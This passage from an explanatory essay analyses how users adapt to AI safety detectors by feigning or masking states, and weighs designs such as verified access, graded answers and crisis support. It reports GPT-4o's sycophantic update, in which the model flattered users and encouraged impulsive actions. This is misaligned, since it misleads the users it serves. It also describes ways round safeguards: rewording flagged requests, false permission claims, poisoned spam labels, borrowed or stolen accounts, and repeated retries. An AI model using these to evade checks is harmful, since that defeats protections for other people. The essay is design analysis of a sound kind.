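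A threshold of 0.40 would produce no errors once users had adapted to it, but it looks much worse than 0.50 on data collected while the threshold was 0.50. To choose 0.40, the company would have to predict how users would respond to the change.

Retraining can also replace a good threshold with a worse one. Suppose the company starts with a threshold of 0.40. Harmless users with true scores up to 0.60 rewrite their messages to score 0.40, which leaves no messages between 0.41 and 0.60. On these data, a threshold of 0.60 would also classify every message correctly, and it seems more lenient. If the company switches to it, harmful users with true scores between 0.61 and 0.80 get through again by rewriting their messages.

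### When evasion gets cheaper

The right threshold also changes if users find easier ways to adapt. Suppose published advice halves the effort needed to lower a score, from 5 to 2.5 per unit. Users now find it worthwhile to lower their scores by up to 0.4, so the company needs a threshold of 0.2 to stop everyone above 0.6.

As before, 600 harmless users have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. The table gives their total burden in units where an ordinary reply is worth 1.

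| Cost per unit | Largest worthwhile change | Threshold needed | Harmless users above it | Their total burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 200 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 400 | 200 |
| 1.67 | 0.6 | 0 | 600 | 300 |

If the cost falls below about 1.67, no threshold on the scale can stop everyone the company wants to stop.

The table assumes that harmless users have seen the advice too. If only people trying to evade the detector have seen it, the rewriting cost for harmless users stays at 5 per unit. With the threshold at 0.2, the 200 harmless users between 0.2 and 0.4 then have to rewrite their messages, and the 200 between 0.4 and 0.6 get refusals because rewriting isn't worth it to them. The company would restore its detection of harmful users but refuse a third of the harmless ones.

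Cheaper evasion also makes retraining less likely to settle. In Perdomo and colleagues' bank simulation, halving the cost of changing a feature doubles ε.

### Masked cases labelled as harmless

The threshold example assumes correct labels, which are hard to get when people mask their distress. In the earlier example, the detector missed 310 distressed users after users adapted, including 240 of the 300 who masked their distress. If the company treats every unflagged conversation as harmless, it will mislabel all 310 in its next training set.

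The new detector should still recognise plain distress, because 90% of those examples are labelled correctly. But 80% of the masked examples are labelled incorrectly, so the detector learns that such messages are usually harmless. If it now catches 5% of the masked cases instead of 20%, the number of missed cases rises from 310 to 355. The company won't notice the increase from its labels, because by definition they show no missed cases.

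In favourable conditions, a detector's own labels can still be good enough for retraining. When Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector every week on its own labels, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary requests. Retraining on human labels for every message gave the same result, while the detector they never retrained caught 95.8%. They attribute the success to how slowly the jailbreaks changed.

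The result was worse when only the first week of data had human labels. At a 1% false-positive rate, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that was never retrained. A detector retrained weekly on human labels caught 99.8%. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers weren't adapting to the detector, so mislabelling could be a bigger problem when users do adapt.

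People have also deliberately given deployed systems false labels. *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), by Elie Bursztein, who worked on protecting Google's services from abuse, describes spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" so that Gmail's filter would learn to let them through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how far they succeeded, but an experiment by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that someone who controlled 1% of the training messages could make another spam filter, SpamBayes, useless.

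People who mask distress don't intend to affect the training data, and nobody has publicly documented them doing so in a deployed chatbot. The feedback loop is a prediction, but it follows directly from using unflagged conversations as harmless examples.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much training data any small group can contribute, comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and requiring the new one to pass a fixed set of carefully chosen examples. The limit on contributions would do little against masking, because masking comes from many unconnected people. The fixed set could show that a new detector was worse at recognising masked distress, but only if the company had already found some real cases to include.

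### False alarms that remove useful context

Honest users who leave out context after a false alarm also change the training data. Suppose 1,000 people ask a coding assistant how to make logins expire, and 20 of them are attackers. At first, 600 of the honest users and two of the attackers explain why they are asking. An explanation is useful evidence that a user is honest, because only 0.3% of the people who give one are attackers, compared with 4.5% of those who don't.

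Some of these explanations mention a theft and trigger false alarms. Word gets around, and 500 of the 600 honest users stop explaining.

| | Honest users | Attackers | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain at first | 600 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Don't explain at first | 380 | 18 | 4.5% |
| Explain later | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Don't explain later | 880 | 18 | 2.0% |

Honest and evasive messages now look alike, so whether someone gives a reason no longer helps a detector trained on the later data tell them apart. To catch as many attackers as before, the detector would have to flag more honest users, who would then have an even stronger incentive to say less.

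Parts of this loop are visible in deployed systems. Developers using OpenAI's Codex have reported false alarms, and some have been advised to reword requests or split up their work. There is no public evidence that this has made a retrained detector less accurate, so the rest of the loop is still a prediction.

### Training on user satisfaction

Companies also train chatbots on users' reactions, which may weaken a behaviour switch that users dislike. Suppose a company scores replies for safety and satisfaction, and adds the two scores after multiplying satisfaction by a weight *w*. A crisis referral scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for satisfaction, while an ordinary reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the referral only if

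1 + 0.2*w* > 0.6 + 0.9*w*,

which means that *w* must be below about 0.57. Above that, the chatbot learns to leave out the referral even if its ability to recognise distress hasn't changed.

A deployed model has shown a similar effect. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

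OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release process included no test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

This shows that training partly on users' approval can weaken a restraint, but that restraint limited flattery and was not a response to a detected state. It is unknown whether the same has happened to crisis referrals. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, newer chatbots stopped making referrals sooner than their predecessors, but that could also be because developers deliberately made them less overbearing.

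### Goodhart's law

These loops are examples of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, originally said that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when someone uses it as a *proxy* for their real goal.

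In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing cases with a high proxy also selects for noise. The highest scores from any imperfect detector will therefore exaggerate the danger on average, even if no user adapts.

In the extremal case, the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not in unusual ones. The sycophantic update is probably an example. A thumbs-up is often a reasonable sign of a good reply, but less so once training has pushed a model towards replies that mainly please people.

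In the **causal** case, the person using the proxy intervenes and breaks its link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of building so many windmills that they change the wind speeds used to plan them. Similarly, a company could reduce the number of crisis flags by raising the threshold, without reducing the number of crises.

In the **adversarial** variant, other people with different goals break the link. Feigning and masking fit this variant best. The definition requires only that the user's goal differ from the company's, so it covers a distressed person who wants to avoid a hotline referral, though "adversarial" is a misleading word for her.

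One kind of adversarial effect is the *cobra effect*, named after a story about colonial India. The authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. A chatbot that gives fuller answers to people who say they are nurses similarly rewards false claims to be a nurse.

More data of the same kind may help with an extremal failure caused by too few examples, but it helps much less with an adversarial failure, because users can react to whatever the new detector learns.

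### Reasons for optimism

Spam filters work well despite decades of determined opponents. In *The War Against Spam* (2007), Google called spam filtering a machine learning success. It reported that its filter caught the overwhelming majority of spam and that users rarely felt the need to check their spam folder for real emails. Google was describing its own product, but its account shows that a detector can still work when its opponents adapt.

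Detectors can use features that are hard for users to change. Gmail combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so a spammer has to get past all of them at once, and rewording an email doesn't improve the sender's reputation.

Some features are hard to change because they are part of what the person wants to do. When the price of bitcoin rose in 2017, people used stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine it on Google's cloud computers. According to Bursztein, Google detected them because mining uses a computer's resources in an unusual pattern. The miners could change their accounts and payment details, but they couldn't easily hide the pattern while mining at full speed.

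Piet and colleagues applied a similar idea to jailbreaks. Their *active monitoring* checks whether a suspicious prompt also makes a model answer other questions known to be harmful. An attacker can reword a jailbreak, but it isn't much use if it doesn't make a model answer such questions. The method caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary requests. It was less accurate overall than the retrained detector but caught some new kinds of attack that the detector missed.

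Some adaptation is real improvement, as when an engineer removes exploit details that she doesn't need. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) cites research on rules that encourage people to improve their real qualifications rather than just appear better. The paper's own algorithms are designed to make manipulation unnecessary. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the number of manipulations stays finite, whereas an earlier method could lead to infinitely many.

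Shen and colleagues assume that the system learns each person's true label after every decision. A bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repays, and an age check can confirm that a user is an adult. But a chatbot company usually doesn't find out whether someone who asked for help sleeping was suicidal.

Many users probably never adapt, although nobody has measured how many. Even in Knorr and Ammerman's phone surveys, about 41% of respondents who recalled having suicidal thoughts while answering said they had never hidden or understated them. Users who don't adapt also make retraining more stable. If only 30% of users react to a detector, the conversations as a whole shift 30% as far as they would if everyone reacted, so ε is 70% lower.

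These reasons apply more to people seeking dangerous help than to people hiding distress. An attacker who wants working instructions has to ask for them in some form, which gives the detector something to detect. Someone hiding suicidal thoughts can leave them out entirely and still have the conversation they wanted.

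## Designs that reduce the reward for feigning and masking

Retraining can help a detector recognise reworded messages, but users keep the same reasons to reword them. A company can also try to change those reasons. In the best-response model, misrepresenting a state pays if

*V*(presented state) − *V*(true state) > *c*,

where *V* is how much the user values the response to each state and *c* is the cost of misrepresenting it. Suppose the student with suicidal thoughts values an ordinary conversation at 1 and a reply with only a hotline number at 0.2. Hiding her thoughts costs her 0.3, because the chatbot then can't help with them. She gains 0.8 by hiding them, so she does. If the crisis reply were worth 0.8 to her, she would gain only 0.2 and would do better to tell the truth.

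Some designs raise *c*, as identity checks do. Others make the responses more alike, so that it matters less which state the system detects.

### Verified access for security professionals

OpenAI announced its identity-verification programme for security work in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary access.

| Access | Who can get it | What changes |
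|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everyone | Nothing; ordinary safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Some models refuse less defensive work, such as malware analysis |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | More models refuse less, including for authorised break-in tests, and specialised cyber models become available |

An individual must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, prove their identity and own a physical security key for signing in. Even then, OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval, and it warns that people who lose all their keys may lose their account. Individuals can't apply for Red, so they get standard safeguards on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

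OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* compares responses at different access levels to a request for working exploit code for a published vulnerability. An unapproved user got a notice that the chat had been flagged. For an approved user, GPT-5.5 wrote the code and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live target, which only a specialised model with tighter access did. Safeguards for approved users still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

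In the notice, OpenAI told unapproved users to apply for access or, if the flag seemed wrong, to try rephrasing the request. The advice to rephrase was meant for honest users, but dishonest ones could follow it too.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. They need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Firms that test clients' defences can apply for Red Team Access. A small firm with no industry credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference. The top tier covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. The program prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service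 attacks and "any request with stated malicious intent".

If a company relies on verification, a user gains nothing by falsely typing "I have permission to test this network". Honest testers also have less reason to mask their work, because they can describe an attack they are investigating and get fewer refusals. But a verified user with a bad purpose still gains by not stating it. Cybersecurity verification programmes also don't help people outside that field, such as a doctor treating an overdose at night or a woman who claims to be a medical student to get her blood test explained.

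Thousands of people use Daybreak, but neither company has published evidence on whether verified users are more candid. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes a hobbyist, Max Justicz, who used Blue to find a severe vulnerability in software that runs on many servers. The maintainers then fixed it. Justicz said he only had to upload a photo of his driving licence to join. An easy check lets in useful amateurs like him, but an attacker could pass it too.

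The companies have disagreed about how widely to open such programmes. According to *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026), OpenAI offered access to vetted bodies at every level of American government in April 2026, while Anthropic kept its strongest cyber model, Mythos, within a small consortium. By October, Anthropic had included Mythos models in all three tiers of its programme.

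### Exclusion, personal data and borrowed accounts

Verification excludes honest people who can't produce the right documents. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, temporary paper IDs or student cards, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It also considers the laws where an organisation works, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

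Even a valid passport may not be enough to keep a Claude account. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, complained of losing their ordinary Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

Verified users also give up privacy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) notes that OpenAI may limit how customers use its more permissive models if it doesn't retain their data. Anthropic requires nearly everyone in its programme to accept data retention.

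In late October 2026, OpenAI told members that from 29 November it would train its models on Blue sessions from personal accounts, even if the member had turned training off. *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that OpenAI had required these members to use a security setting that turns training off automatically. The sessions can contain clients' code and unfixed vulnerabilities. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a separate opt-out after members objected. The company has since told customers they can keep opting out, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

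OpenAI said it wanted the data partly to improve its safeguards against cyber misuse. That is plausible, because sessions from verified defenders show work that looks suspicious but is probably honest, and a detector trained on adapted messages lacks such examples. But a tester who fears that OpenAI will store a client's secrets has a new reason to leave out context, even though refusals have become rarer.

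Users can get around an identity check by using someone else's identity. Cheng's *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* describes resellers who pay Indonesians to open and verify accounts for customers in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. One student recruited about 20 people and split the payment for each completed job, about US$3, with the person who did it. She didn't know who would end up using the accounts.

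Criminals also sell access to stolen accounts. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, says Google's researchers found such access on sale at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promised a free replacement if the AI company blocked the account. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that passes customers' requests through a pool of accounts, which may make it harder to see what any one customer is doing.

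These cases involve ordinary accounts, and an account with verified cyber access would presumably cost more. A physical key stops a thief who has only a password, but it doesn't stop an owner from handing over the key. OpenAI has added further checks for its most dangerous cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the company checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, and by default accepts API requests only from approved networks.

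### Answers that depend less on intent

A chatbot gives users less reason to misrepresent themselves if it bases its answer more on what that answer would let someone do than on why they want it. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way, using a method it calls *safe completions*. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two stages. The model first learns from examples in which it reasons about OpenAI's rules. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to how dangerous they are and rewards helpful ones, including safe alternatives to what the user asked for.

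As a simplified illustration, suppose training multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. For a question about a dangerous chemical, the three possible answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation without instructions | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Full instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |

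The general explanation is the best answer whether the user is a student or a poisoner, so neither gains much by claiming to be a chemist. A user who openly states a bad purpose may still get less help, as under OpenAI's rule about the bomb, so users still have some reason to mask their purpose. Leaving out details burdens honest experts who need them, but verified access could give these experts a separate route.

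OpenAI tested safe-completion training by comparing GPT-5 with its predecessor o3, which was trained to refuse, and by running controlled experiments. The training improved safety on requests that could serve good or bad ends, made the remaining failures less severe and made the answers more helpful. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the training caused the improvement, because GPT-5 and o3 also differ in other ways. Neither comparison shows whether users lied less.

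*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a smaller change, which keeps the model's refusals but adds explanations and safer alternatives. These refusals may annoy users less, but anyone who wants the refused details has as much reason to feign as before.

### How people judge partial answers

*Let Them Down Easy!*, a 2025 experiment on refusal styles, tested a similar idea with people. In it, 480 Americans each judged eight exchanges with a chatbot. The experimenters gave each participant a harmless motive for half of the questions and a malicious one for the rest. In one case, the participant wanted classic jokes either for a light-hearted book or to use against a group of people. The chatbot either answered in full or refused in one of four ways: flatly, with an explanation, by suggesting a safer topic, or through *partial compliance*, which gives general information without usable details.

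The style of the reply and how well it matched participants' expectations affected ratings far more than the user's motive did. Even participants playing malicious users liked full answers best. Partial compliance was the best-liked form of refusal, and it reduced positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Participants playing malicious users reacted worse to justified refusals than those playing harmless users did to unjustified ones. The experimenters conclude that detecting intent accurately would still be useful, even though motive had only a small direct effect on ratings.

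The result supports graded answers for users whose intent is unclear, with some reservations. The participants were acting, and a person who really wants to hurt someone may care more about the missing details. The study also measured how people felt, not what they wrote next, and someone who likes a partial answer could still pose as a nurse to get the rest.

The partial-compliance answers were also deliberately vague and didn't disclose that the chatbot was withholding anything. This gives a person testing the detector less feedback, but it may mislead honest users, like the shopkeeper with the stolen login, who got an answer that looked complete but wasn't. A chatbot could give the same general information and say that it has left out some details, but the experiment didn't test that combination.

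The researchers examined nine existing models and found that they rarely used partial compliance, and used it less often than the other refusal styles. Six systems that score answers during training or evaluation also often ranked it last. Companies may therefore have to change their training before models use partial compliance, the refusal style that people dislike least.

### Asking before switching

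A chatbot can ask a question before it refuses or starts a crisis response. Whether this rewards lying depends on what the chatbot does with the reply. If it gives a full answer to anyone who says "I have permission", users learn from the question what to claim.

A chatbot can limit its reply to what the user's stated purpose requires. For example, if a user says she wants to test her own server, the chatbot can explain checks that require her to be logged in as its owner. These checks give an honest owner what she needs, but an intruder who makes the same claim can't use them, so the chatbot doesn't have to decide whether the user is lying.

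Questions about facts can also recover context that an honest user left out. If the coding assistant had asked the shopkeeper whether anyone had already misused a login, he could have mentioned the theft. But he would have mentioned it only if he believed a "yes" wouldn't lead to another refusal.

In a possible crisis, asking users if they are suicidal is a poor way to decide who gets a crisis reply. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 135 suicidal users and 999 others. Suppose again that half of the suicidal users and 80% of the others deny being suicidal when asked. If the chatbot gave a crisis reply only to those who didn't deny it, the share of these replies reaching suicidal users would rise from 12% to 25%, but about 67 suicidal users would get an ordinary reply. It would be safer to use the answer to decide what kind of help to offer, and to keep withholding dangerous information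 whatever the answer.

Questions slow down everyone who gets them and can feel like an interrogation. Nobody has published a test of whether asking first makes real users more honest. The experiment on refusal styles used single exchanges with ready-made replies, so participants could not clarify anything.

### Crisis replies that continue the conversation

The most direct way to reduce the reward for hiding distress is to let users who disclose it keep the conversation they fear losing. A chatbot can say that it is concerned, offer a hotline and still talk about the exam or break-up that the user came to discuss. If a hotline link stayed on screen, as Gemini's does, the chatbot would not need to keep suggesting the hotline.

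This design mainly reduces masking. It gives people little new reason to feign, since somebody who pretends to be suicidal gets only a sympathetic conversation, as long as distress doesn't unlock dangerous information. But it can't remove fears about what happens outside the chat, such as a police visit, and many patients say such fears keep them silent. An app that can alert someone would have to explain exactly when it does so.

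Offering both conversation and a referral is harder for a model than giving a fixed referral. A pleasant conversation may keep someone from seeking human help, and the model has to respond carefully for an hour or more to someone who may be getting worse. The evidence from users is mainly about their preferences, such as the rankings in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey. No trial has shown that people in distress would disclose more to a chatbot of this kind.

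### Modes that users can see, choose or contest

People who can see which mode is active don't have to guess from the chatbot's tone. Daybreak has a visible switch in the Codex app, which OpenAI leaves off by default even for approved users. Some older setups have no switch, and Infobae mentions a forum user who wanted to know how to tell when a Codex session counted as Daybreak. That status could determine whether OpenAI would train on the session.

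A user who can turn a mode off openly doesn't need to evade it. This works for modes that protect only the user, such as a gentler style for emotional subjects, but not when other people are at risk, because an attacker will always choose the less restricted mode. Daybreak therefore lets only vetted users choose that mode.

The usual objection to letting users decline protection is that those who need it most will do so. The earlier example of crisis alerts shows when this matters. In that example, 600 of 1,000 people in danger disclosed their suicidal thoughts if the chatbot only referred them to a helpline, and 400 did if it could also alert someone. Suppose users can refuse alerts, so all 600 disclose, but only 100 accept them.

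| Attempts prevented per 100 disclosures with an alert | Referral only | Alerts for everyone | Optional alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 30 | 30 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 35 |

Optional alerts prevent the most attempts if alerts are only moderately effective, because the 200 people who fear alerts can refuse them and still speak openly. If alerts are very effective, mandatory ones prevent more attempts. The calculation also assumes that users trust the company to honour a refusal. Users could make this choice in advance, while calm, which may reflect their wishes better than a decision made during a crisis.

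Appeals work best when there is evidence to check. An adult can prove her age, and Anthropic lets rejected applicants for cyber access try again after seven days with stronger evidence. But a user can't prove that she isn't suicidal, and her denial looks the same as one from someone hiding a crisis. An appeal could still restore ordinary conversation for her while keeping risky information blocked. Companies already use optional and contestable modes, but they haven't published anything on whether these modes reduce feigning or masking.

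### Randomised thresholds

With a fixed threshold, a tiny change to a message can turn a refusal into an answer. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) studied rules that change the probability of a favourable decision gradually. They judged a rule by its accuracy minus the effort that deserving people spend on adapting. For a broad class of assumptions about that effort, they proved that the best such rule gives nobody a reason to adapt.

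In the earlier example with risk scores, each user gains 1 from an answer and loses 5 for every unit by which they lower their score. Suppose the chatbot always answers when the score is below 0.5, never answers when it is above 0.7, and answers with a steadily falling probability in between. A user at 0.6 has a 50% chance of an answer. Rewriting her message to score 0.5 would guarantee an answer, but the expected gain of 0.5 would only match the loss of 0.5, so she leaves it alone.

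In an example with 600 harmless users spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 and 400 harmful ones spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, the best fixed threshold is 0.4. It makes no mistakes, but harmless users put 100 units of effort into rewriting. The random rule requires no rewriting from them, but it wrongly refuses about 25 harmless users and answers about 25 harmful ones. If each mistake counts the same as one unit of effort, the random rule is better, with a total loss of about 50 instead of 100. A company worried about cyberattacks may still prefer the fixed threshold because it answers no harmful users.

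The random rule is also unstable. Once nobody rewrites, the company would make fewer mistakes with a fixed threshold at 0.6, so it is tempted to switch, and then users start rewriting again. Braverman and Garg suggest limiting how precisely the system can observe people. The company can commit to this more easily than to ignoring information it already has, and in some of their examples it makes decisions fairer between groups and more accurate.

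Randomness is harder to use in chat because people can ask again. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the same random result for a repeated request, even if the user rewords it or switches accounts. Treating identical users differently may also be unlawful in some settings, and randomly withholding a crisis response from someone in danger would be hard to defend. The theory covers only one feature, and nobody has tested it with chatbot users.

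### The trade-off between the designs

The table compares these designs with two simpler policies: making a switch harsher, and giving fuller answers to anyone who makes the right claim. The four middle columns show how each would probably affect the reward for feigning or masking.

| Design | Harmful feigning | Harmless feigning | Harmful masking | Harmless masking | Tests with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
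| Harsher switch | Raises if a claim avoids it | Raises if a claim avoids it | Raises | Raises | Indirect, from phone surveys |
| Fuller answers for bare claims | Raises | Raises | Little effect | Little effect | None known |
| Verified access | Lowers | Lowers | Little effect | Lowers for approved users | In use, effect unpublished |
| Graded answers | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers, except for distress | Satisfaction only |
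| Questions that narrow the answer | Lowers | Little effect | Little effect | Lowers | None known |
| Continued crisis support | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Lowers | Preferences only |
| Optional or contestable modes | Raises without checks | Lowers | Little effect | Lowers | In use, effect unpublished |
| Randomised threshold | Lowers if retries fail | Lowers if retries fail | Lowers if retries fail | Lowers if retries fail | None known |

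Making a switch harsher can defeat its purpose. Let *s* be its strictness, from 0 to 1, and suppose a share *s* of the people it is meant for hide their state to avoid it. If everyone else gets protection in proportion to *s*, the total protection is *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.16 at a strictness of 0.2, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.16 at 0.8. The strictest of these switches protects no better than the mildest, and four times as many people hide their state to avoid it. A company can do better by making the response less unpleasant without making it less protective, which is the idea behind continued crisis support.

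Giving identical responses whatever state the user seems to be in would remove the reward for lying, but some differences in response protect people. If a chatbot answered questions about medicine doses the same way whether or not the user seemed suicidal, nobody would gain by hiding suicidal thoughts. But the chatbot would have to either give the dose to suicidal people or refuse it to every parent whose child has a fever.
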